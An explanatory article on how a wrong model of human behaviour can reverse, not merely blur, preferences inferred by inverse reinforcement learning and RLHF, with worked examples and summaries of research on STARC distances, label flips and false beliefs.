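# When a wrong model of human behaviour reverses an inferred preference instead of blurring it

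## What does it mean for an inferred preference to be reversed rather than blurred?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists do it when they estimate from purchases how much shoppers value a product, and engineers do it when they build a recommender system from clicks or train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. Somebody then uses the result, for example to set a price or choose what appears in a feed. If the inferred preference is slightly off, people get somewhat less of what they wanted. If it is reversed, more effort to satisfy it leaves them worse off.

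Both kinds of error are possible because nobody observes a preference directly. An observer sees purchases, clicks and movements, and has to treat the preference behind them as a latent variable, a quantity that explains the data without appearing in it. To infer the preference, the observer needs a human model, which is a rule for predicting how a person with given preferences would behave. The observer usually represents the preference as a reward function (economists say utility function), which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for the person. The observer then looks for a reward function under which the human model would have produced the recorded behaviour.

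A woman eats in the same canteen every working day, and takes the soup on 73 days out of 100 and the curry on the other 27. An observer who assumes that people mostly take what they like better infers that she prefers soup. But suppose she arrives late, the curry has already sold out on 73 days out of 100, and she takes it whenever there is any left. Then she prefers curry, the reverse of what the observer inferred, and another year of lunches would only make the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

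### The human model and how it goes wrong

Most human models in use assume that people are rational apart from some noise. The standard version is Boltzmann rationality, which borrows its formula from physics. A person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b))

where R(a) is the reward of option a and the sum runs over every option b in the choice set, the options the person actually chose among. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. When the behaviour stretches over many steps, the long-run value of an action takes the place of R(a).

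With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(a) − R(b))))

The chance of choosing a is then a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in reward. With β = 1, the canteen figure of 73% for soup gives a difference of about 1 in soup's favour. With β = 2, the same lunches give a difference of about 0.5, still in soup's favour.

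Two families of methods use these formulas. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions, such as an expert driver's steering and braking. It usually assumes that the driver is optimal or nearly so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two outputs they prefer. Developers use those answers, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula, to fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well.

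Misspecification is any difference between the assumed human model and how people really behave, and there is always some. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The usual formulas fall far short of such an account, and researchers can distinguish real human data from data simulated with these formulas.

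*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formalises the problem. A person with the true reward function R* behaves according to some real rule g, so the observer sees g(R*). The observer assumes a different rule, f, and settles on a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The question is how far R_h is from R*. R_h fits the data perfectly. In the canteen example, the person takes soup on 73% of days, exactly as the observer's model predicts.

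A wrong reward function is good enough for someone who wants a machine to copy an expert, as long as it yields the right actions. It becomes a problem when the reward function itself guides decisions in new situations, for instance when the canteen decides what to set aside for her.

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives an example in which people want cold drinks on warm days, but the sales data leave out the temperature. The fitted model may blur the buyers' preferences, either by becoming less certain about what they like or by pulling the utilities of the drinks closer together so that chance explains more of the choices. More dangerously, it may attribute the effect of temperature to another variable that is correlated with warm weather. For example, if kiosks charge more in the heat, high prices go together with buying cold drinks, and the model may put a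 positive weight on paying more.

### Three scales of reversal

An inferred preference is blurred when it has the same direction as the true preference but is weaker or less certain. In a sign reversal, it has the opposite direction, which can happen on three scales.

A preference can be reversed at three scales. The smallest is a single pair of options, as when a person prefers curry to soup but the inferred reward function ranks soup above curry. The next is the weight on one feature. Many reward functions are weighted sums. For example, a flat's reward might be one number times its quietness plus another number times its closeness to work. A reversal here gives a negative weight to something the person likes, or a positive weight to something the person dislikes. The largest scale is the order of all policies. A policy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation,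 and a reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward. If the inferred ranking is the exact opposite of the person's, the policy it ranks highest is the one that is worst for the person.

Reversals of a pair or of a feature weight are much more common than a reversal of the whole order, largely for mathematical reasons. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite an earlier result that if two reward functions never strictly disagree about a pair of policies, then either they order all policies the same way or at least one of them is flat, meaning it gives every policy the same score. So any inferred reward function that is neither flat nor exactly right about the order gets at least one pair backwards. Reversed pairs are almost unavoidable, though many will involve policies between which the person has little preference. A feature weight is harder to reverse, but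 one unrecorded circumstance that is correlated with the feature can be enough. Reversing the whole order requires getting every comparison backwards.

An error that only blurs a preference at one scale can reverse it at another. Suppose a tenant's true weights are 3 for a quiet flat and 2 for one close to work, and an observer infers 1 and 2. Both inferred weights have the right sign, so the weight on quiet is blurred but not reversed. But given a quiet flat far from work and a noisy one close to it, the tenant would prefer the quiet flat and the observer would pick the noisy one. A claim that a method "reverses preferences" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale, such as single weights or pairs of options.

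### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Counting reversed pairs doesn't measure how much they matter. Nor does the Euclidean distance between reward functions, treated as lists of numbers, because it can place an opposite preference closer than an identical one. If curry has a reward of 0.01 and soup −0.01, swapping the two numbers reverses the preference but gives a reward function only about 0.03 away. Multiplying the original numbers by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged but gives one 1.4 away, about fifty times as far. More generally, for any reward function R that is not flat, a tiny multiple εR and its negative −εR can be arbitrarily close, yet they order all policies in opposite ways.

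Skalse and colleagues developed a family of distances that avoids this, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The calculation starts by standardising the rewards, which removes differences that cannot affect the ranking. In a one-off choice, adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the ranking, so subtracting the average is enough. In tasks with many steps, two subtler changes also preserve the ranking. The first, potential shaping, adds reward when the person enters a situation and takes it back when they leave. Formally, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The second shifts reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average the same. These two changes, together with multiplying all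 rewards by a positive number, are the only ones that preserve the order of all policies.

The next step, normalising, divides each standardised reward function by its length, so that only its direction remains. A flat reward function has zero length once standardised, so it stays at zero. The last step takes the Euclidean distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate use a version that halves this distance so that it runs from 0 to 1.

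Suppose the woman in the canteen has true rewards of 3 for curry and 1 for soup. Subtracting the average gives 1 and −1, and dividing by the length gives 0.71 and −0.71. An observer who infers 10 and 9 gets the same two numbers after the same steps, so the distance is 0. The inferred preference is only half as strong as the true one, but this doesn't affect the STARC distance, because strength alone does not change which option comes first. An observer who infers 1 and 3 gets −0.71 and 0.71, at a distance of 1. One who infers 5 and 5 has a flat reward function, at a distance of 0.5. With two options, these are the only possible distances.

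With three or more options, the distance can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 still means that the two reward functions put all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they put them in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate put unrelated reward functions at about 0.5. Strictly, their formula gives 0.5 for the distance to a flat reward function, and about 0.71 for two reward functions at right angles, where neither carries any information about the other. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for three dishes are at right angles to rewards of 1, −2 and 1.

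The STARC distance is useful because it bounds the worst-case loss. Suppose a system moves the person from one policy to another because the inferred reward function scores the second at least as high. The person's loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies available, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. There is also always some such move for which the loss is at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

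The link holds up reasonably well in experiments. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.856 between one STARC distance and the loss from optimising the wrong function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure. They also tested STARC on a simulated robot arm, without the halving, so the scale ran from 0 to 2. The negative of the true reward function was farthest from it, at 1.71, and a random reward function was at 1.38. This order was correct, but sampling noise distorted the values. A reward function that differed from the true one only by potential shaping scored 0.90 when it should have scored 0. Such estimates are therefore safer for ranking candidates than for measuring how wrong any one of them is. They also require the true reward function for comparison, which researchers have in a simulation but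 not for a living person.

A STARC distance also applies only to a particular environment. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which every step may slip diagonally. Two reward functions both average +1 for moving right and −1 for moving left on that grid, so the distance between them is 0 and observing behaviour there cannot distinguish them. One of them, however, penalises a straight step to the right and compensates by rewarding the slips. Without slipping, it favours going left, while the other still favours going right.

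### Why a wrong sign costs more than a weak one

In the canteen example, software now sets aside one lunch for the woman each day. Curry is worth 1 to her and soup 0. The software picks curry with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the inferred difference in reward and replacing β with the software's optimisation strength. At strength 0, it ignores the estimate and is equally likely to pick either lunch. The table gives the average value of her lunch for an accurate estimate (+1 in favour of curry), a blurred one (+0.2) and an equally weak but reversed one (−0.2).

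| Strength of optimisation | Accurate (+1) | Blurred (+0.2) | Reversed (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With the blurred estimate, she loses some value under moderate optimisation, and stronger optimisation makes up the loss. With the reversed estimate, she loses only 0.05 at first compared with the coin toss, but the same extra optimisation reduces the value of her lunch to almost nothing. The outcome depends on the sign of the estimate and barely on the size of the error, since −0.2 and +0.2 are close together.

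Having only two options limits the damage, because the worst the software can do is serve soup every day. There is no such limit for a system that can raise a quantity indefinitely or search for options nobody had thought of. Blurring does this little harm only when nothing competes with the blurred feature. The tenant whose taste for quiet was underestimated would also lose out under strong optimisation, because the underestimate had already reversed the ranking of two options.

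### Reversed compared with what?

Calling an inferred preference reversed means comparing it with a true preference, which requires a standard for what the person truly prefers. The working standard here is what the person would choose after reflection, when informed about the options. By that standard the late diner prefers curry, which could be checked by offering her both dishes. It is harder to say what someone prefers when they watch videos until two in the morning and wish the next day that they had gone to bed. Judged by their choice in the moment, they preferred the videos. By the reflective standard, an inference that they want more late-night videos has the wrong sign. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the viewing and still disagree about whether the preference was reversed, if they used different standards.

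The standard is thus a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as the person's preference that behaviour alone cannot establish. Whether a single true preference always exists is disputed, and Steinhardt notes that a consumer's preferences may not fit any utility function. If a person would go either way on reflection, the inference cannot reverse their preference, because they have no preference for one option over the other.

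## Which errors only blur, and which change the sign?

Suppose the canteen now has plenty of both dishes. On reflection, the woman prefers curry to soup by 0.5 on the reward scale. But the soup is at the start of the queue, and when she is in a hurry she tends to take the first dish she reaches. An observer who doesn't know the layout can still correctly infer that she prefers curry if her preference is stronger than the pull of the soup's position. The Bradley-Terry model lets us compare the two exactly.

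### When a bias outweighs a preference

The log-odds of curry are the logarithm of the chance that she takes curry divided by the chance that she takes soup. In the Bradley-Terry model they equal β·Δ, where Δ is the true difference in reward. A bias adds a term b that has nothing to do with how good either dish is for her:

log-odds = β·Δ + b

The observer's human model has no b in it. The observer divides the log-odds by β and takes the result for the difference in reward:

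fitted difference = Δ + b/β

If b pushes the same way as the preference, the observer overstates the preference. If b pushes against it, the observer understates the preference when b is smaller than β·Δ and gets its sign wrong when b is larger.

Suppose β is 1 and the position of the soup contributes −0.8 to the log-odds of her taking curry. The log-odds are then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so she takes curry on 42.6% of days, and the observer infers a difference of −0.3, in favour of soup. If the position contributed only −0.4, she would take curry on 52.5% of days, and the observer would infer a difference of 0.1, which is a fifth of the true difference but still in favour of curry.

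More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. The standard error of the fitted difference is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of choices and p is the share that went to curry. After 100 lunches it is about 0.2, so the fitted difference of −0.3 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and a careful observer would reserve judgement. After 10,000 choices, by her and by people just like her, the standard error is about 0.02, and −0.3 is about 15 standard errors away. The standard error measures only random variation in the choices, so it doesn't include the bias from the soup's head start.

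Because the formula divides b by β, the same bias distorts the inferred preference more when people choose less reliably. If the woman had a β of 2, her preference would contribute 1.0 to the log-odds, which outweighs the 0.8 from the position, and the observer would infer a difference of 0.1 in favour of curry. With a β of 0.5, a bias of just over 0.25 would reverse the inference. So tiredness or boredom, which on their own only add noise, also reduce the amount of bias needed to reverse the inferred preference.

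A bias can reverse the inferred preference only if it keeps pushing choices in the same direction. Suppose the canteen swaps the two dishes on half the days, so that position favours soup by 0.8 on some days and curry by 0.8 on the others. She now takes curry on 60.6% of days, and the observer infers a difference of 0.43 in curry's favour. Position affects each day's choice as strongly as before, but now it only blurs the inferred preference.

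### Errors that leave a single pair the right way round

An observer who is wrong about β multiplies every inferred difference by the same factor, which preserves both the signs and the trade-offs. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong β never changes the order of policies, however far off it is, and that any other error in the Boltzmann model can change that order. They assume that the real β is positive and constant throughout one person's behaviour.

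Random mistakes in recording the choices are less innocent. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat the judgements behind RLHF as the product of two stages. A rater first decides according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then something (distraction, or somebody tampering with the data) flips the label with probability ε. If p is the chance that the rater really prefers an option, the chance that the label favours it is

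(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)

If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, an option's lead over 50% in the labels is its true lead multiplied by 1 − 2ε. This factor is 0.6 with 20% flips, zero with 50%, and negative above that. For a true difference of 0.5, 20% flips shrink the fitted difference to about 0.30, and 60% flips reverse it to about −0.10.

| What the observer overlooks (true difference 0.5, β = 1) | Share of choices for curry | Fitted difference |
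|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| β is 1, not 2 | 62.2% | 0.25 |
| 20% random flips | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| 60% random flips | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| Bias of −0.4 | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| Bias of −0.8 | 42.6% | −0.30 |
| Bias of 0.8 that changes sides | 60.6% | 0.43 |

Flipping more than half the labels in a whole dataset would take something drastic, such as a rating form with its two buttons swapped. But Xu and colleagues argue that the flip rate depends on what the rater is judging. If so, a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped can contain a minority of hard comparisons in which most labels are wrong. Their method estimates the flip rate for each pair from the length of the two answers, how improbable their wording is under a language model, and how clearly the model in training separates them. Their training rule ignores a pair whose estimated rate is 50% and, above that, can train towards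 the answer labelled as worse. This repairs a reversal if the estimate is right, but creates one if the real rate is below 50%.

Uneven rates of label flips can reverse a ranking even if every rate is below 50%. Suppose a rater values a long answer at 1.0, a short one at 0.8 and a bad one at 0. The rater compares each good answer with the bad one, but never the two good answers with each other. The long answer is tiring to read, so 30% of the labels in its comparisons flip, while none of the short answer's do. The fitted values are 0.37 for the long answer and 0.80 for the short one. Both still rank above the bad answer, but the observer ranks the short one above the long one. A rater who is careful with some comparisons and careless with others can cause the same reversal, because β then varies between comparisons.

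When people compare two options directly, the inferred preference keeps the correct sign as long as they pick the better option more than half the time, whatever causes their mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove a version of this for any number of options and steps. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to identify the best policies correctly exactly when, in every situation, the person's most likely action is the best one. Someone who takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random meets this condition. Skalse and Abate also prove that a model of perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification.

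The test ensures only that the top of the ranking is right. Suppose the woman takes curry on 50% of days, salad on 30% and soup on 20%, but likes soup better than salad. The observer correctly infers that curry is her favourite, but wrongly infers that she prefers salad to soup, and so would serve her salad when the curry runs out.

### Why a harmless error can still reverse a feature weight

Observers often want to infer weights on features so they can evaluate options nobody has compared. An error that only blurs the preference within each pair can still put the weights in the wrong direction, depending on how the features are distributed in the data.

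The link function is the curve that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve, whereas a rater with 20% random flips follows a flatter one that levels off at 20% and 80%. In 1983 the economist Paul Ruud found a condition under which a wrong link function leaves the direction of the fitted weights unchanged, and the statisticians Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan generalised the result in 1989. The condition is that, among comparisons with the same true difference in reward, the average of each feature is a linear function of that difference. With enough data, the fitted weights are then the true weights times a common factor. Normally distributed features meet the condition, however strongly they are correlated, as do features with any other distribution whose contours of equal density are concentric ellipses.

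The observer minimises a loss that is convex in the predicted difference, so replacing each prediction with the average prediction among comparisons with the same true difference cannot raise the expected loss. The condition on the features makes those averages a linear function of the true difference, so some multiple of the true weights fits at least as well as any other set of weights. The multiple is positive if people are more likely to choose an option the better it is. The proof assumes that the features affect the choice only through the true difference in reward, so the result covers a wrong curve but not a bias towards one feature.

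The features of flats rarely follow an elliptical distribution. A tenant might value each extra point of quiet at 1 and a balcony at 0.5. In some comparisons, the flats differ only by one point of quiet, a true difference of 1. In the rest, one flat is three points quieter and also has a balcony, a true difference of 3.5. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the better flat wins 63.9% of the first kind of comparison and 78.2% of the second. An observer who ignores the flips fits differences of 0.57 and 1.28. At 0.57 per point, three points of quiet are worth 1.71, so the observer infers that the balcony is worth 1.28 − 1.71 = −0.43.

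The flips only blurred each individual comparison. But they shrank the large difference more than the small one, and the model could account for this only by inferring that the tenant dislikes balconies. A landlord who acted on this inference would remove the balconies. Comparing two flats that differ only in the balcony would have prevented the mistake.

The more familiar danger is a feature that sways people but is missing from the records. For features on a common scale (a standard deviation of 1), a linear approximation gives

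fitted weight ≈ w + ρ·v

where w is the true weight on the recorded feature, v is the pull of the omitted one, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the tenant gives quiet a weight of 0.3. Attractive photographs in the listing sway the tenant with a strength of 0.9, although on reflection they shouldn't matter. Quiet flats tend to have worse photographs, with a correlation of −0.5. The observer records how quiet each flat is but not how it was photographed, and fits a weight of 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15. Software that used this weight would look for noisy flats.

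If the features are normally distributed, the formula gives the correct sign and only the size is approximate (a logistic fit gives about −0.14). With no correlation, leaving out the photographs would shrink the weight on quiet to about 0.27, because their effect would look like noise. The sign changes once the correlation is more negative than about −0.33, where ρ·v cancels w. The canteen soup is an extreme case of the same problem, because soup was always the first dish in the queue. Swapping the dishes brought the correlation between soup and position to zero.

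### Does a nearly correct human model give a nearly correct reward?

All the biases so far were large enough to show up in a person's behaviour, if anyone knew where to look. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) used mathematics and experiments to test the hope that inferred rewards get steadily closer to the truth as researchers refine their human models. It measured error in the human model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two agree, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

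Their negative result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions. Pick any human model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small. There is always some conceivable person who behaves within that tolerance of the model, whose likeliest actions are the recorded ones, and whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues put the squared error at more than half of the largest possible. (Strictly, an estimate in the middle of the range can only be out by a quarter.)

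In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ says which end is better. The person prefers numbers near 0 but greatly overvalues a very narrow range around 1. An observer who sees a single choice, at 1, infers that the person prefers numbers near 1. Because the range is so narrow, the person's behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the observer's model, and the person would almost never choose a number in that range.

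The bias also has to affect exactly the actions that ended up in the data, so a new batch of demonstrations would reveal it. Hong and colleagues themselves consider the case contrived and unlikely in practice. The soup's head start, by contrast, recurs in every new batch.

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Once raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations the person meets.

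With plenty of data, the observer picks the parameters with the lowest average loss. The loss at the true parameters exceeds that minimum by no more than the divergence. Since the loss curves upwards by at least c, parameters far from the observer's choice would exceed the minimum by more than that, so the true parameters must be close to the ones the observer picks.

A bound on distance guarantees the correct sign only if the preference is strong enough. In the canteen, the model predicts curry on 62.2% of days and the real rate is 42.6%, a divergence of 0.079. If differences in reward can range from −1 to 1, the model's c is about 0.197 and the bound on the squared error is 0.81. The actual squared error is 0.64, which is within the bound, as the theorem requires, but the observer still serves the wrong dish.

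The bound rules out a reversal only if it is smaller than the square of the true difference, which here requires a divergence below about 0.025. That corresponds to a bias of about 0.45, close to the real threshold of 0.5. For a preference of 0.1, the divergence would have to be below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues also apply the bound to people who misjudge where their actions lead and to people who care too little about the future. In both cases the divergence is at most a constant times the size of the mistake, but the constant can be so large that this linear bound guarantees very little. For wrong beliefs about where actions lead, the constant includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 at the discount factor of 0.98 used in their experiments. With five actions and a goal worth 3, a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives an upper bound of 750, compared with a divergence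 of 0.079 in the canteen.

Log-concavity also fails in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the appeal of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, as if two prizes lay in that direction and θ set how much the person valued each. Going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A person with θ = 1 and a person with θ = 9 find going up equally attractive, though they want different prizes. If the observer has little other evidence, a very small error in its model of the person could determine which of the two values of θ it infers.

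### What the experiments could and could not show

The experiments by Hong and colleagues supported the optimistic view. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past squares of lava or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The person had either short-sightedness or an illusion of control, meaning a belief that moves go astray less often than they do. The observer assumed neither bias. As the biases grew, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally to the divergence.

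They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the observer has to infer where the pad is. The simulated players either misjudged their engines or were still learning the game.

In the test with real people, ten players steered the lander. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players' pooled flights, then shifted the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The inferred location of the pad improved along the way, and no small error in the model produced a terrible estimate.

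These are tests of blurring, though. In the gridworlds, the observer could only infer a value between 1 and 4 for the goal, and the waypoint was worth 1, so the observer could never rank the goal below the waypoint, however short-sighted the person was. In the game, the unknown was a position, and an estimate of a position can be far off but has no opposite in the way that a liking for quiet does. Pooling the ten players also produced one average human, and nobody checked whether the inference went wrong for any individual player.

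### Reversals from arbitrarily small errors

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure the error in the reward with the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. They also drop the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best.

One of their theorems applies to any human model in which a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. For any disturbance in behaviour, however slight, there are two reward functions with almost opposite orders whose predicted behaviour differs by less than that disturbance. This is possible because preferences can be very weak. If the woman prefers curry by 0.004, she takes it on 50.1% of days, and a bias of 0.008 towards soup lowers that to 49.9%. The bias threshold still applies,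 but her preference is so weak that almost any bias exceeds it.

Setting a minimum length for reward functions doesn't rule out such cases. Nearly all of a reward function's length can come from potential shaping, which has no effect on choices, so a long reward function can still express almost no preference.

This theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the best and worst policies differ very little in value for someone who hardly cares about the outcome. Getting their order completely wrong therefore loses almost nothing in absolute terms. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the result depends on rewards close to zero, and that suitable assumptions about the true reward could exclude them. Their other negative results on misspecification do not depend on such rewards.

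Those results concern the discount rate and the dynamics (the probabilities of where each action leads). For example, suppose a person can either stop now for a reward of 0 or take an option that gives a reward of a immediately and c one step later. The person discounts by 0.94 per step, but the observer assumes 0.95. From the person's behaviour, the observer correctly infers that the two-step option is worth 0.5 more than stopping. Any a and c that satisfy a + 0.95c = 0.5 fit that inference.

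If the observer infers c = 1 and a = −0.45, the option is worth 0.49 at the person's real discount rate, which is a negligible error. But c = 100 and a = −94.5 fit the behaviour just as well, and they make the option worth −94.5 + 94 = −0.5, so under the inferred reward function, the person should stop.

A slight mistake about the dynamics can also change the sign. Suppose an action leads to one of two places, and the observer thinks the chances are 50:50 when they are really 51:49. If the rewards for the two places are −99 and 101 respectively, the action's expected reward is 1 under the observer's odds but −1 under the real ones.

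Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where actions affect what comes next, however close the assumed discount rate or dynamics are to the real ones. An observer who uses an ordinary model of human behaviour then cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. This is because two reward functions can produce identical behaviour under one discount rate and be almost exact opposites under another, at a distance close to 1. Any single reward function inferred from that behaviour must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

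A completely flat reward function is also 0.5 away from the truth, so the theorems show that an observer may do no better than with no information, but not that the observer will infer the opposite of the truth.

The 2024 theorems show that even if the assumed discount rate and dynamics are nearly right, the inferred order of policies is not guaranteed to be similar to the true one. In 2023 the same two researchers had written that it presumably would be.

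### Worst cases and typical cases

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount rate leads to a proportionately small error in the reward, while Skalse and Abate prove that no error is small enough to be safe. Both results are right because the two groups allow the observer different reward functions. In the gridworlds of Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was the value of the goal, so the observer could not infer a reward of −94.5 now and 100 later. Skalse and Abate admit every possible reward function, including that one. They note that some of their negative results can disappear when the range is narrower. For instance, if only a single step in the whole environment carries any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best.

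How worrying this is in practice depends on whether people's true rewards are large and nearly cancel out, like −94.5 and 100. Skalse and Abate argue that assumptions about the true reward do not help much, because for every true reward function there is a misleading one that fits the same behaviour. They also argue that a learning method that favours certain reward functions, such as simple ones, can at best halve the worst error. But that result concerns only the worst error. A method that favoured modest rewards would choose 1 and −0.45 in the example above, and it would go badly wrong only for people whose true rewards are large and nearly cancel out. Some decisions do have that structure, such as giving up a lot now to save for retirement or to train for a new career, but choosing between two lunches does not.

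If a person choosing between two chatbot answers judges each as a whole, there is no later step to discount, so the theorem about discount rates doesn't apply. The ordinary bias remains, and it can arise without an adversary or strange rewards.

To estimate roughly how much harm such a bias does in a typical case, suppose β is 1 and the true differences between pairs of options follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A bias of 0.8 towards one side then reverses 29% of the pairs, and a bias of 0.1 reverses 4%. The bias reverses only preferences weaker than itself, so the losses are small too. Cutting the bias from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts the average loss about 55-fold. On these assumptions, the optimists are right that improving the human model reduces losses more than proportionately.

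However, the calculation assumes that the bias is unrelated to anything an optimiser could exploit. That assumption fails if attractive photographs sway every tenant in the same direction. The mistakes then add up to a negative weight on quiet instead of scattering over many unimportant pairs, and a system that searches thousands of flats for the highest score will pick the flats where that weight matters most.

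## Which mistakes about beliefs, options and self-control reverse the inference?

In the canteen, a strong enough liking for curry could outweigh the soup's head start. Whether a stronger preference can overcome other biases depends on what causes them. People may have false beliefs about what their actions do, overlook an option, give in to temptation, or misremember how something felt.

### False beliefs

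American visitors to London sometimes step in front of a car because they look left out of habit, while the nearest traffic is coming from the right. They want to cross safely, and they know which side the British drive on. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, use these visitors as an example of a choice that nobody can sensibly read as a preference. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, had named this kind of mistake characterization failure, in which a person chooses badly because of a faulty picture of the options or their consequences.

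An observer who assumes that the visitor has seen every car can get one of his preferences backwards. Suppose the visitor steps out 90% of the time when the left is clear and 10% of the time when it isn't, and the left is clear 80% of the time whether or not a car is coming from the right. He then steps out 74% of the time in both cases. The observer would infer that he prefers stepping in front of a car to waiting, by about 1.05 on the reward scale, but would also infer that he gives the car itself zero weight, since he steps out just as often without one.

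Roadworks can make this worse by letting traffic through from one side at a time, so that the left is clear exactly when cars are coming from the right. The visitor then steps out 90% of the time when a car is coming on the near side and 10% of the time otherwise. An observer who records only the near-side cars infers that the visitor puts a weight of +4.4 on stepping in front of one.

The difference between the two streets lies in how the visitor's beliefs relate to the facts. Suppose a person gives a feature the weight w and acts on how much more of it one option seems to have than the other. The observer records the real difference instead. As a linear approximation,

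fitted weight ≈ w · s

where s is the average change in the believed difference when the real difference goes up by one. Beliefs that follow the facts loosely have an s between 0 and 1, so they only blur the weight. Beliefs unrelated to the facts have an s of 0, as on the ordinary street. The weight reverses only if s is negative. When exactly one of the two options has the feature, the person has to be wrong about which one more than half the time, the same threshold as for flipped labels. Guesswork rarely does that badly. A rule that works somewhere else can, like the habit of looking left.

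The clearest case is a user who has the controls backwards. She wants to reach the right-hand end of a corridor but thinks the left button moves her right. She presses it, moves left, and keeps pressing after she reaches the wall. An observer who assumes she understands the buttons infers that she wants to be at the left-hand end, and software that acted on this inference would keep her there.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tested simulated users moving around a 7×7 grid with scrambled controls. Each user wanted to reach a particular square and pressed buttons that would have been nearly optimal if the controls had worked as the user believed. A standard IRL method, which assumed that users understood the controls, failed to recover useful rewards. Usefulness was measured by how much true reward a policy collected after being trained on the inferred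 rewards. The same method succeeded when it used an estimate of the users' beliefs, so the assumption about beliefs had caused the failure.

Most of these failures probably don't reverse the inference, though. There are 24 ways to assign four buttons to four directions, and only one of them sends the user the opposite way on every press. Averaged over all 24, a press meant to move towards the goal does so a quarter of the time, moves away from it a quarter of the time and moves sideways half the time. The movements of many users, taken together, therefore don't show where the goal is. The observer may infer the opposite goal for one user and a square off to the side for another.

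A milder false belief leaves more evidence of what a person wants. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who ignored inertia and thought the arrow keys set a dot's speed, when they accelerated it. The user overshot the target and swung back, or shot off the edge of the screen. Real people make similar mistakes, and their intuitions about projectiles resemble Aristotle's physics more than Newton's. When the dot swings back and forth around the target, an observer can still tell roughly where the target is.

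Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with help from software. Playing alone, they crashed so often that their average agreement with the statement "I didn't crash" was 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 7. An observer who assumed they understood the game's physics could easily have inferred they didn't mind crashing. Their play made more sense under the physics of a slower game. The software therefore worked out where each press would have taken the craft in the slower game, and steered it there.

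With this help, the players crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and their enjoyment rose from 3.92 to 5.92. They had evidently not wanted the results of their button presses. The improvement is weaker evidence that the software had correctly identified their beliefs, because the help also slowed the craft by 30% and made it easier to keep upright, which most players would like anyway.

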